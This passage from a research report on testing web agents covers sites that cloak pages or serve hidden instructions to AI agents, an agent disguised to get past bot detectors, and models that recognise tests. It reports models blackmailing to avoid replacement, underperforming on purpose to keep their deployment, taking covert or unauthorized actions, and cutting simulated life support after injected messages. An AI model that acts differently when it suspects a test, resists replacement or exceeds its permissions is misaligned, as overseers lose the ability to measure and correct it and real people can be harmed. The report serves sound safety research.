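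### If the hostile page is the evader

One way to apply this history to web agents is to compare a hostile web page to the malware, the program that records pages for a replay to the sandbox, and an agent in ordinary use to the victim's computer. In this comparison, the page evades the recording program by cloaking. Miramirkhani and colleagues noted in 2017 that some malicious pages had already begun to withhold their attacks from analysis systems.

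The comparison with malware sandboxes works well for archives of hostile pages collected from the web, but it doesn't apply to attacks that testers write themselves. A recorder with no cookies or browsing history looks like a newly reset sandbox, and correcting one or two of these signs may achieve little if the attacker can use others.

The analogy also breaks down because the attackers have different targets. Ordinary malware can attack almost any machine except an analyst's. A page containing instructions for AI agents is useful to its owner only when an agent reads it, so the owner has reason to pick out agents and show everyone else something harmless. Such a page is more like malware made for a particular target, which, as Maffia and colleagues explain, checks whether it has reached the right machine.

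Malware analysts try to make a sandbox look like a computer that a person uses. A recorder of web pages would instead need to look like an agent, because a site that attacks only agents would show a harmless page to a visitor that seemed human. A tester can arrange this by running the real product from the same servers that customers' agents use. An attacker who can't tell those visits from customers' visits can't avoid the test without also giving up victims, much as malware authors would give up victims if their malware avoided virtual machines.

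A hostile web page is harder to study than malware in one respect. An analyst who has a malware file can examine the code that checks for a sandbox, or change the result of that check and run the file again. A website can choose its victims on the attacker's server, so a tester sees the page it returns but not the rule that selected it.

### If the model is the evader

In the other reading, the AI model under test corresponds to the malware. It behaves better in the test than in real use because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Test sites may well be recognizable in the same way as sandboxes. A shop with no past orders or an account with no old messages looks as unused as a freshly installed computer.

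Malware and AI models differ most in intent. A malware author writes the sandbox check and the harmless behaviour to fool an analyst. A model may react to features of a test site without aiming to deceive the tester, or even without recognizing the test. GPT-4o, for instance, may have refused more often on the mock sites just because they were simple.

The direction of the effect is also less certain for AI agents than for malware, which has an obvious reason to behave better under observation. A model that takes its surroundings for a test might become more careful or, as Chiang and colleagues expected with mock sites, less careful. A difference between test and live behaviour therefore does not by itself show that the sandbox made the agent look safer.

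Not all of the best methods for detecting such malware carry over to language models either. Balzarotti and colleagues could give a program identical answers in two environments and still catch it behaving differently, because it could detect differences between the processors. A language model usually has no such access and learns about its surroundings through its inputs, including web pages and tool results. Given the same inputs and settings, it should behave the same way in a test as in real use, apart from random variation, so this kind of comparison would find nothing.

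A tester has to change the suspected cues, as Maffia and colleagues did when they switched false answers on and off. Adding a plausible order history to a test shop without changing the attack would show whether the empty history had affected the result. Each version would need many runs because a model's responses vary.

This dependence on inputs also gives testers an advantage over malware analysts. Testers must imitate everything that reaches the model, but not every detail of a physical machine. That is feasible for a single recorded page but much harder once the agent leaves the recorded path.

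## Sites that show different visitors different pages

A recording can hold the wrong page from the start if the site uses cloaking, which began as a way to cheat search engines. A site would show people one page and show a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, another page stuffed with popular search terms. *Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages* (2006), a report of a talk by Baoning Wu of Lehigh University, explains that a single copy of a page can't reliably reveal cloaking. Detecting it requires fetching the page once as a browser and once as a crawler, but a replayed web environment normally keeps only one copy.

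### Software that hides pages from crawlers

By the mid-2010s, criminals could buy ready-made cloaking software. In *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues analyzed ten packages obtained through underground forums and priced from $167 to $13,188. The six most sophisticated packages used much the same checks.

All six checked the visitor's User-Agent, a label that every browser or program sends with its requests to identify itself. Well-behaved crawlers put their own name, such as Googlebot, in it. All six also compared the visitor's network address with lists of known crawlers. One list cost $350 a year, came with updates twice a day and held 54,166 addresses, most of them belonging to search engines. Another covered more than 51 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies and a few universities.

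Three of the packages tested whether the visitor's browser ran JavaScript, the code inside a page, because simple crawlers don't run it. This is a crude form of browser fingerprinting, which identifies visitors by technical details such as their fonts, screen size and graphics hardware.

Some packages also checked how visitors behaved. Two of them treated anyone who came back within 24 hours as a crawler, so a recorder that returned the same day to check its copy would have received the harmless version. Two required visitors to click from one page to the next within minutes, because crawlers tend to queue links and open them later.

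To find cloaking in use, Invernizzi and colleagues visited each page three times as each of 11 kinds of visitor. They then trained a classifier to separate cloaking from innocent differences, such as a layout for phones. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of ordinary pages and missed 18% of those labelled as cloaked. It flagged 11.7% of top-100 Google results for luxury brands, and 4.9% of advertisements for weight-loss products and popular apps.

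Invernizzi and colleagues had chosen search terms that attract fraud, and the choice of terms strongly affects how much cloaking a study finds. They cite an earlier study that found cloaking in 2.2% of Google searches for trending terms, but in 61% of the results for one very specific search for a prescription drug.

### How phishing sites stay off blocklists

Phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords, use cloaking to hide from the crawlers that feed browsers' lists of dangerous sites. In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019) measured how much this helps. With PayPal's permission, they put 2,380 harmless imitations of PayPal pages on new web addresses and reported them to ten anti-phishing organizations. Some sites let everyone in. Each of the others admitted only one group: phones, desktop computers in the US, desktop computers outside the US, visitors missing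 from a list of known crawlers, or browsers that ran JavaScript.

In the talk *Wild Wild Phish*, co-author Doupé reports the results of the main experiment, which used 1,980 of the sites. Of the open sites, 49.4% were blocked by at least one browser, compared with only 23.0% of the cloaked ones. Blocking took an average of 126 minutes for open sites and 238 for cloaked ones. No browser blocked a site that admitted only phones. These figures are from 2018 and may be too pessimistic now, because several organizations improved their detection after Oest and colleagues told them about the gaps.

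In 2018, a tester who used these blocklists to find hostile pages to record would have found cloaked sites less than half as often as open ones. The archive would therefore have underrepresented cloaked attacks even if the recorder had captured every listed page correctly.

Other checks are part of the page's code and run in the visitor's browser. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) found them on 35,067 of 112,005 phishing sites, or 31%. The share rose from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. Some checks wait until the visitor moves the mouse, clicks a button or closes a pop-up. Others read cookies or the name the browser reports, delay the hostile content, or show it only at random. The researchers found the checks by forcing every branch of the code to run, as analysts do with malware. They also put up 150 phishing sites with such checks and reported them. According to Doupé, Chrome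 and Opera blocked none and Microsoft Edge blocked 21.

If the check that selects which version a visitor gets runs on the server, the recorder receives one version and the archive contains no trace of the other. If the check runs in the page's code, a replay that runs this code will repeat the check on the agent, which a static snapshot can't do. The agent might then get a hostile version that the recorder never received, provided that the archive includes everything this version needs.

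### How a site can recognize an agent

Phishing sites hide from automated visitors, whereas a page that attacks AI agents has reason to pick them out.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) demonstrated this on an internal website at the software company JFrog. People who opened the site saw ordinary programming documentation. When the server recognized an agent, it served a page that required a secret key stored on the user's computer as proof of identity. The attack worked on the coding agent Cursor whether it ran Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

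The test covered only one site and one agent, and Zychlinski doesn't report the number of runs. It also lacks a comparison in which people and agents received the same page. It therefore shows that a site can attack only agents, but not that doing so makes the attack more likely to work. It does make the attack harder to notice, because a user who opens the page to check it will find nothing wrong.

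Agents are fairly easy to pick out, even when they use an ordinary browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test site. Browser details helped only a little, because several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated the agents from people and from one another. Cloudflare's widely used bot detection recognized only one of the seven. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also tries to identify individual agents, using their behaviour, traffic timing and connection details. A site that can tell agents apart could limit its attack to the one its owner knows how to divert.

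Some of this recognition may depend on the particular machines in the laboratory. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, trained a detector on the browser and connection details that Wang had recorded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on browsers it hadn't seen before, but only 0.62 on devices it hadn't seen before.

Nilforushan and colleagues also tested whether an agent can be built to avoid detection. Two existing detectors had flagged all 139 sessions in which ordinary agents filled in forms. The researchers then built an agent that disguises its browser and imitates human typing and mouse movements. The same detectors flagged none of its ten sessions, and on live sites it got past the access checks in 71 of 80 tasks. It still reacted to new form fields at more regular intervals than people did. The researchers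 compared it with only 11 sessions by six people, so it's hard to say how well the disguise would work against a determined site owner.

Such a disguise would protect an agent from pages that attack only agents, but it would also help spammers and scrapers. The best-known AI companies instead give their page-fetching services public names.

### Comparing visits that differ only in name

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how sites respond to those names. Their system, PARALLAX, opens each page 18 times within a minute or two. It visits first and last as Chrome. In between, it visits once under each of 15 other names and once more as Chrome, in random order. All the visits come from the same network address and use the same software, which imitates the way Chrome connects. Only the declared name changes, except that one visitor also asks for a different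 file format.

The visits still can't be compared word for word, because many pages change by themselves. Headlines rotate and advertisements come and go. PARALLAX uses the two outer Chrome visits to measure this. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the page's main text on those visits, and $x$ the text served to a visitor with another name. The system breaks each text into overlapping runs of five words. The distance $\delta$ between two texts is the share of all their runs that appear in only one of them. The change that PARALLAX attributes to the name is then

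$$\Delta = \min\big(\delta(b_1,x),\ \delta(b_2,x)\big) - \delta(b_1,b_2)$$

Suppose the two Chrome copies of a news page differ by 0.10 because of new headlines. If an agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12, then $\Delta$ is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05. If half of the article is missing, the agent's copy will differ by about 0.5, and $\Delta$ will be about 0.4, well above the threshold.

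This measure often misses short additions. An injection can be a single sentence, and a 12-word sentence changes only about 2% of the runs in a 1,000-word page. PARALLAX therefore also counts the words in sentences that appear in neither Chrome copy, minus the number the page typically adds by itself. On a test set of 1,480 pages, nearly all with planted changes, the two measures together caught 97% of the changes, while the distance alone caught 25%.

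The third Chrome visit is a check against false alarms. Any difference between it and the other Chrome visits must be chance, so Chen and colleagues set their thresholds to flag such differences on no more than 1% of sites. Without those thresholds, a plain comparison of texts would have flagged 7.2% of sites for differences between Chrome visits and 7.7% to 8.9% for differences between Chrome and an AI service, so nearly all of the apparent cloaking would have been noise.

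### Refusals are common and altered pages are rare

Chen and colleagues started with the 10,000 most popular web domains in October 2026. They excluded domains that didn't serve ordinary pages, refused even Chrome or duplicated another site, which left 4,705 distinct sites. The table gives the share of these sites that treated each name differently from Chrome on at least one of up to three pages per site.

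| Declared name | Refused | Served an altered page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, third visit | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User (opens pages for ChatGPT's users) | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude-User (opens pages for Claude's users) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ClaudeBot (collects training data) | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests (a common programming tool) | 23.1% | 2.6% |

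About one site in five refused a visitor that identified itself as ChatGPT-User but served the same software when it identified itself as Chrome. In a repeat test four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of visitors with AI names recurred, so these are lasting policies rather than temporary faults.

Most of the sites refused a false Googlebot about as often as a false ChatGPT-User, so they were not singling out AI. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver pages on behalf of other sites, served 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. Akamai's customers were suspicious of bots in general, and 32% refused even the invented one. Cloudflare's customers let the invented bot in almost everywhere, but 27% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests a rule written for AI names. A change to one company's default settings could therefore alter what agents receive on thousands of sites at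 once.

Altered pages were much rarer, and few had anything to do with AI. The invented bot received them on 2.9% of sites, so the AI names added 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Many were shorter or simpler versions that a site sends to anything that doesn't look like a browser.

### A name that a site can check

Anyone can claim to be ChatGPT-User, but only OpenAI can send requests from OpenAI's network addresses. AI companies publish their addresses so that sites can check such claims. PARALLAX couldn't send requests from those addresses, so every site that checked would have recognized its AI visitors as impostors.

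To see how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's own page-fetching tool to open 326 pages. Sites had refused to serve 180 of these to a visitor falsely identifying itself as Claude-User. The real tool received 77% of those 180, and sites blocked it on only 2%. It declined to open another 14%, for instance because the site's operator had asked such tools not to read it. Of 60 pages that sites had served normally to the false Claude-User, the real tool received 95%.

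The sites were therefore mostly refusing visitors who couldn't prove their identity. If the same proportions held for all the sites that refused the false Claude-User, the real one would fail to get a page on about 4% of popular sites, more often because it chose not to fetch the page than because the site refused it. This estimate is rough and covers one company. Agents built on open software have no published addresses, so they would face the same higher rate as the false Claude-User if they identified themselves honestly.

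### Text served only to AI

Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the text that sites sent to agents but not to browsers, then reviewed the suspicious cases by hand. They found four sites where this text was addressed to AI systems. Two of them served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers.

The fourth, a major news publisher, gave every visitor with an AI name a separate page. An outside company produced this page, which contained a bank's sponsored text marked as an advertisement for agents. Browsers and the false Googlebot received the article without the advertisement. This isn't an attack, but an attacker would need the same method. A reader who asks an assistant about the article can't know that the assistant's copy included an advertisement.

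Most text written for AI was visible to everyone. Of 77 sites whose pages for AI visitors contained wording typical of instructions to a model, 76 served the same text to browsers. Chen and colleagues found three of the four sites above only through the manual review, because the text on those sites didn't match the list of typical wordings. They may have missed a few more such sites, but probably not many among the pages they visited.

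### What a replay inherits from its recorder

These results mean that the pages in a replay depend partly on how the recorder identifies itself. A research team that honestly labelled its recorder as an AI agent and ran it from a university could expect to lose about a fifth of popular sites. Labelling it as Chrome instead wouldn't recover them all. In a smaller set of 1,028 sites, 10.4% of those that served a full Chrome browser refused a simpler program that only claimed to be Chrome, and 19.3% refused a full browser that called itself ChatGPT-User.

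Pages that a site refuses to serve to the recorder can distort an archive in two ways. The tester may drop them, which overrepresents sites that allow bots. Or the recorder may save the refusal notice as if it were the page, and the notice can't hijack an agent. Testers can easily prevent both problems by looking through the archive, or avoid them by having a person record the pages in an ordinary browser.

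But a recording of a person's browsing also makes agents look more exposed than they are, because it contains pages that some agents would never receive. If a shop blocks an agent, a hostile review on that shop's site can't reach it. For an agent without a verified address, a replay of popular sites could overstate the number of pages that could expose it to an attack by about a fifth. For Anthropic's tool, the overstatement would be closer to 4%.

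When a site serves an agent an altered page, the difference usually matters. Chen and colleagues had six open models answer questions from both versions of a page. When the agent's version had lost text, the share of pages with answers that differed in an important way was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than for two Chrome copies. Few sites serve altered pages, though, and an agent that reads a shorter page also sees fewer places where someone could have left an injection.

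The study is mildly reassuring about replays of popular sites. An ordinary browser records nearly all the content that a named AI service would receive from these sites, and none of the differences was an attack. Someone who records a well-known shop or forum and adds their own test injections probably misses little because of cloaking today.

Chen and colleagues found that four of 4,705 popular sites served something special to AI, and they found no hostile pages among them. That count is almost no help in judging archives of hostile pages, because it doesn't measure how many hostile pages hide from the recorder. Hiding could be rare or nearly universal among pages that attack agents, and the count would be the same.

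The nearest comparison is phishing, where about 31% of sites used checks in the browser to hide from crawlers in 2018 and 2019. If pages that attack agents hid from recorders as often, a static archive might miss nearly a third of the attacks. This is a guess, because the two kinds of attacker may have different reasons to hide. Phishers adopted cloaking because crawlers were finding their pages and browsers were blocking them. Attackers who target agents may not face that pressure yet, and until they do, it is less work to show every visitor the same malicious page.

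### What the measurement could miss

PARALLAX would have missed nearly all sites that attacked only verified agents. The real fetcher opened 326 pages. If one page in 200 had contained content shown only to real agents, the fetcher would have had about a one in five chance of seeing none. The pages also weren't a random sample, because Chen and colleagues chose them based on how each page responded to the impostor.

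The main sweep also didn't run the pages' JavaScript. In the study by Invernizzi and colleagues, half of the cloaked advertisements showed their real content only to visitors that ran JavaScript. A site with that rule would have sent the same harmless copy to PARALLAX's Chrome and ChatGPT-User requests, so comparing them would not have revealed the cloaking. Chen and colleagues repeated the sweep with real browsers on 2,000 sites, but only for four user-agent names besides Chrome.

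The visitors also did nothing that a site could watch. They opened pages without logging in, searching or filling in forms, and the researchers left out login pages and shopping carts. Many browsing agents use a real browser, so a site may have to recognize them by how they type and scroll. A site that did so would have treated all of PARALLAX's visitors alike. A site could also wait to change its pages until an agent reached the checkout, where a diverted agent can do the most harm.

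PARALLAX compares only text, so it would not detect a changed image or a new destination behind the same link text. The pop-ups that defeated SnapGuard used both a hidden link and a changed background image.

All the visits took place within about a week, and most went to well-known sites, whose owners have a reputation to lose. Chen and colleagues added 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million. Between 7.8% and 10.9% of these refused the services that open pages for users, a smaller share than among the well-known sites. But this sample still excludes the addresses that an attacker would most likely use. The imitation PayPal sites in PhishFarm were all on new domains, which no popularity ranking would have included. The old search results showed cloaking in 2.2% of one set of searches and 61% of the results in another, which suggests that cloaking can be far more common where criminals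 are active than a survey of ordinary sites would show.

Testers could learn more by recording each page twice at the same moment, once in an ordinary browser and once through the agent they intend to test, and keeping both copies. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI search services, which could flag any text that appears only in their own copy. Recording pages twice needn't take much computing, since the sweep of the popular sites took about two hours on one machine. Comparing the copies would expose a site that chooses its victims by name or network address. To find a site that changes its pages only after a visitor behaves like an agent, testers would have to let the agent carry out whole tasks on the live site while a person or a second browser follows the same steps.

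## Models that recognise when they are being tested

Evaluation awareness could distort scores even if a recording captured every hostile page. The effect depends on whether a model can distinguish a test from real use, whether it mentions this in its output, and whether it then acts differently. Recent models can often make the distinction but seldom mention it. It is much less clear how this affects their behaviour, and some of the best evidence points in the opposite direction from the usual worry that models behave more safely when they recognise a test.

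### How well models can tell

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made an early measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from benchmarks and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it had an 83% chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

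The UK AI Security Institute later tested Claude Opus 4.6. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. A model that called everything a test would score 100% on this measure, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes real sessions for tests. Suppose a model spots 80% of tests but also mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests. If only one session in a thousand is a test, about 98% of the sessions it identifies as tests will be real. An agent that is usually right when it suspects a test in a sandbox could therefore be wrong nearly every time it suspects one in real use.

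*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. The laboratory Neo Research made the finding. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

A model can recognise a test even when it runs on the live web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks models to find obscure facts online, and decrypted its answers. The web pages were real, so the model probably recognised the test from its questions.

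### What models leave unsaid

Reading what a model writes is the easiest way to look for evaluation awareness, but it would have missed nearly all of it in Opus 4.6. O'Brien reports that the model disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor, even though its recognition of evaluations rose.

The number of such remarks can also change for reasons largely unrelated to recognition. In Anthropic's automated audit, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals in a new way, according to a summary, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, of the model's system card.

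Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal states. One of its tools, a natural language autoencoder, describes a model's internal activity at a given token in ordinary English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example from a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. The model behaved well and nobody mentioned grading, but at several points the tool described the conversation as an exercise that someone was scoring.

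For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored audit transcripts on a scale from 1 to 10, as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains. An investigating model with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then rates it:

- A score of 1 means that the readings show no sign of the state in question.
- Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does.
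- Scores of 6 or more mean that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice or action.

Evaluation awareness here means that a model internally treats the situation as a test and lets that influence a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on this measure in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

A transcript counts towards the 43% if the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, but also if it decided that nothing was real and behaved worse. In the LessWrong post that explains the scoring, cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, and that its wording leaves even the prevalence unclear. The complaint is fair, because nobody can correct a safety score for evaluation awareness without knowing whether to raise or lower it.

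The score also depends on a judge's opinion of what another model found with its tools, and a reading that mentions a test doesn't prove that suspicion of being tested caused the choice.

In some transcripts from Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.1, the model privately judged that it was being tested and behaved well. In others, it thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorized action anyway, or complied with a request it believed was meant to test whether it would refuse. The review covered transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so it couldn't show which response is more common.

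### Which way behaviour changes

The best-known comparison suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 ran a company's email and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers told it to first consider whether the scenario was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

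The gap is large, but the model itself sorted the runs into the two groups, so something in a particular run might have made it both more suspicious and less inclined to blackmail. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found firmer evidence in the same year. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts their finding that a model's reasoning about being tested caused it to take fewer covert actions.

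Results from 2026 are less consistent. Gravity7 also describes work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which Gemini recognized artificial scenarios but did not reliably behave better in them. It took more unethical actions when it believed a scenario was a puzzle or a hacking exercise. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of stated awareness that Apollo had seen, and in its reasoning it described the scenarios as traps for testing alignment. It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its deployment.

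OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares safety tests with production use on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models studied succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable production situations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

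Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the models knew about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Describing the purpose of the evaluation changed the rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. The gap between test and production was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, so wrong guesses presumably lowered the scores.

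An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems to contradict this. Adding one line to the start of the prompt, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. But the line hinted at the test's objective as well as revealing the test. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

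A model's comments about being tested may also be a poor guide to how much the test affects it. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* analyses 32,000 runs on six models. Test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than statements in the model's reasoning that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that discarding runs in which a model mentions a test would leave much of the effect in the data.

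OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may adapt their answers (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Hsu and Arnesen's measurements, which OpenAI published a month earlier, show that a model trying to give the answers evaluators hope for, which is the usual fear, can guess wrong and score worse.

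### What gives a simulation away

The most detailed list of cues comes from an experiment that did not involve websites. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put AI agents in charge of life support on a simulated moon base with four crew members. From the seventh shift onward, the readings the agent had to check came with a hostile message arguing that keeping the crew alive was not its job. In early runs the agents worked out that the base was a simulation, and Habdank removed the cues they mentioned.

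The right-hand column of this table gives the nearest equivalent in a web test. These equivalents are inferred from how such tests work, since Habdank tested no web pages.

| Cue in the life-support simulation | Correction | Nearest equivalent in a web test |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment readings of zero on the first shift | A day of simulated running before the agent starts | An account with no past orders or messages, common in copied and invented sites |
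| Timestamps counting from zero | Ordinary calendar dates | In a recording, pages dated months before the agent's own clock |
| The same time on two successive readings | A clock that moves with every action | In a recording, identical headlines and stock levels after a reload |
| Placeholder names for the crew | Names of living astronauts | Test users and made-up sellers, mostly on invented sites |
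| Sensor names typical of one known simulator | Realistic equipment names | A shop from a well-known benchmark, or an address on the tester's own machine |
| Test files within the agent's reach | A restricted workspace | Similar files, if the agent can read the computer's disk as well as the browser |
| Vanishing crew members and inconsistent units | Repairs to the simulator | In a recording, errors at unrecorded addresses and search boxes that do nothing |

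A replayed page avoids placeholder names because its content is real, but that content is deliberately fixed at the time of recording. A tester can set the agent's clock back to the recording date so that the dates match, but the page still won't change when the agent reloads it. A static snapshot gives the agent fewer chances to notice that the page is a recording, because nothing on it responds to the agent's actions.

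Habdank's corrections seemed to work better on the agents' written reports than on their recorded reasoning. In 672 episodes, only three reports contained the word "simulation" or a close relative, and the agent did not claim to be in one in any of those. In its reasoning, Grok 4.7 used such words before any hostile message arrived in 54 of 72 episodes (75%), and in nearly all of these it did so on its first shift. The share was 8% for Grok 4.6 and between 3% and 34% for three versions of GPT-6.

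Counting words is a crude measure, because an agent may suspect a simulation without mentioning it, or use the word in another sense. But the difference between the two Grok models is too large to be chance, and Grok 4.7's longer reasoning doesn't explain it. A newer model may therefore recognise a sandbox that seemed realistic to its predecessor, so testers would have to check again with every new model.

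The attacks used in web security tests are another cue, and more realistic pages would not remove it. Many fixed attacks come from public benchmarks or closely resemble them, and recent models have probably read about them in training. An agent may therefore recognise from the hostile text both that it is in a test and what the test is for.

### What suspicion does to injected text

An agent that guesses it is being tested for resistance to injections may read a page more warily than it would in a real online shop, so the sandbox makes it look too safe. It may instead conclude that no money will move and that the injected instruction is part of the test, and then do something it would refuse to do on a live site. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of open models, describes the same two possibilities for safety tests in general.

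Let $a$ be the share of sandbox runs that the agent takes for tests, and $b$ the share of live visits that it mistakes for tests. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p_t$ when the agent believes it is in a test and $p_r$ when it believes the situation is real. If nothing else differs, then

$$\text{live rate} - \text{sandbox rate} = (a-b)(p_r-p_t)$$

A model can recognise every test and still get an accurate score if it acts the same way regardless, because then $p_r = p_t$. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

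Suppose the agent suspects a test in 80% of sandbox runs ($a$) and 5% of live runs ($b$), and attacks succeed 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. The overall attack success rate is then 1.8% in the sandbox and 4.8% live. If suspicion instead makes the agent careless, so that attacks succeed 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% when it doesn't, the rate is 4.2% in the sandbox and 1.2% live.

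The formula also limits how far recognising tests can lower the measured failure rate. If an agent recognised 80% of the tests and resisted every attack in them, all its failures would come from the other 20% of runs. A sandbox failure rate of 2% would then correspond to a live rate of at most 10%, provided that the recognised runs were otherwise typical. This fivefold error is serious, but it is much smaller than the rise in MetaSecAlign's failure rate under adaptive attack. The limit disappears as recognition approaches 100%, because the agent's live behaviour must then be estimated from very few unrecognised runs.

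Habdank recorded both whether the injections succeeded and whether the agent showed signs that it recognised the test. With Grok 4.7, Habdank varied how the agent's instructions described the channel that carried the hostile message. When they described it as the agent's own commission, the agent switched off life support in all six episodes, and it had called the setting a simulation in five of them. When they described it as a channel for messages from peers, the agent had again called the setting a simulation in five of six episodes, but it never switched anything off.

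Awareness was equally common in both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. It could still have had some effect, because only one episode in each group showed no sign of awareness, which is far too few for a comparison. Results from the other models add little. GPT-6 cut life support once in 33 episodes when the message came through the trusted channel, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 voices suspicion of tests significantly more than earlier models, but Habdank had no record of its reasoning.

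In one early run, an agent found the attack in the simulator's files, where it was labelled as test material, and refused it. Habdank left this run out of the analysis, and it is only one case, but it fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that knowing the purpose of a test matters more than knowing that it is a test.

The attack on the Grok models also exploited doubt about what was real. The attack's story was that the base was a rehearsal, the crew were part of the exercise, and passing meant switching off life support. An attacker on the live web can similarly tell an agent that a payment page is part of a test. One agent in the experiment rejected the story partly because the plant behaved in a physically consistent way. If web agents also weigh such evidence, a stopped clock or broken search box would make the story more believable in a sandbox than on a real site, and the sandbox would overstate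 how well this kind of attack works.

O'Brien considers evaluation awareness much less central to security tests than to tests of a model's abilities or tendencies. A security test usually measures how vulnerable a model is to attack, which has little to do with how the model tries to appear. This argument is persuasive for the simplest hijackings, because an agent that doesn't notice anything wrong with an instruction has no reason to treat it differently in a test. It is weaker for a model that notices the instruction and then reasons about whether to follow it, because the model's beliefs about the situation can affect that decision.

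What a model thinks is being tested probably depends on the attack. A blunt injection from a public benchmark makes it obvious that the test is about resisting injections, which should help the agent refuse. An ordinary-looking pop-up, like those in AdaptiveVPI, doesn't reveal this, so an agent that suspects a test may well assume that it has to finish the shopping task, and click. Evaluation awareness would then inflate robustness scores most on the old, blunt attacks, where scores are already best. This prediction is based on tests that did not involve web pages.

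*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* located the internal activity that accompanies test awareness in open models, then strengthened or weakened it and measured how the models behaved. Developers could use this method to check it. Running the same injections with awareness turned up and then turned down would give estimates of $p_t$ and $p_r$. Outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public.

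The remaining term, $b$, matters even if a sandbox is perfectly convincing, because an agent that mistakes a live site for a test may be careless with real accounts. Anthropic's audits now measure this by counting seriously harmful actions that a model takes after concluding that its situation isn't real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely to cause such harm than Mythos 5, whose unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK government test.

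## Agents that treated real people and websites as part of a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a routine test of how well AI agents can hack. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines.

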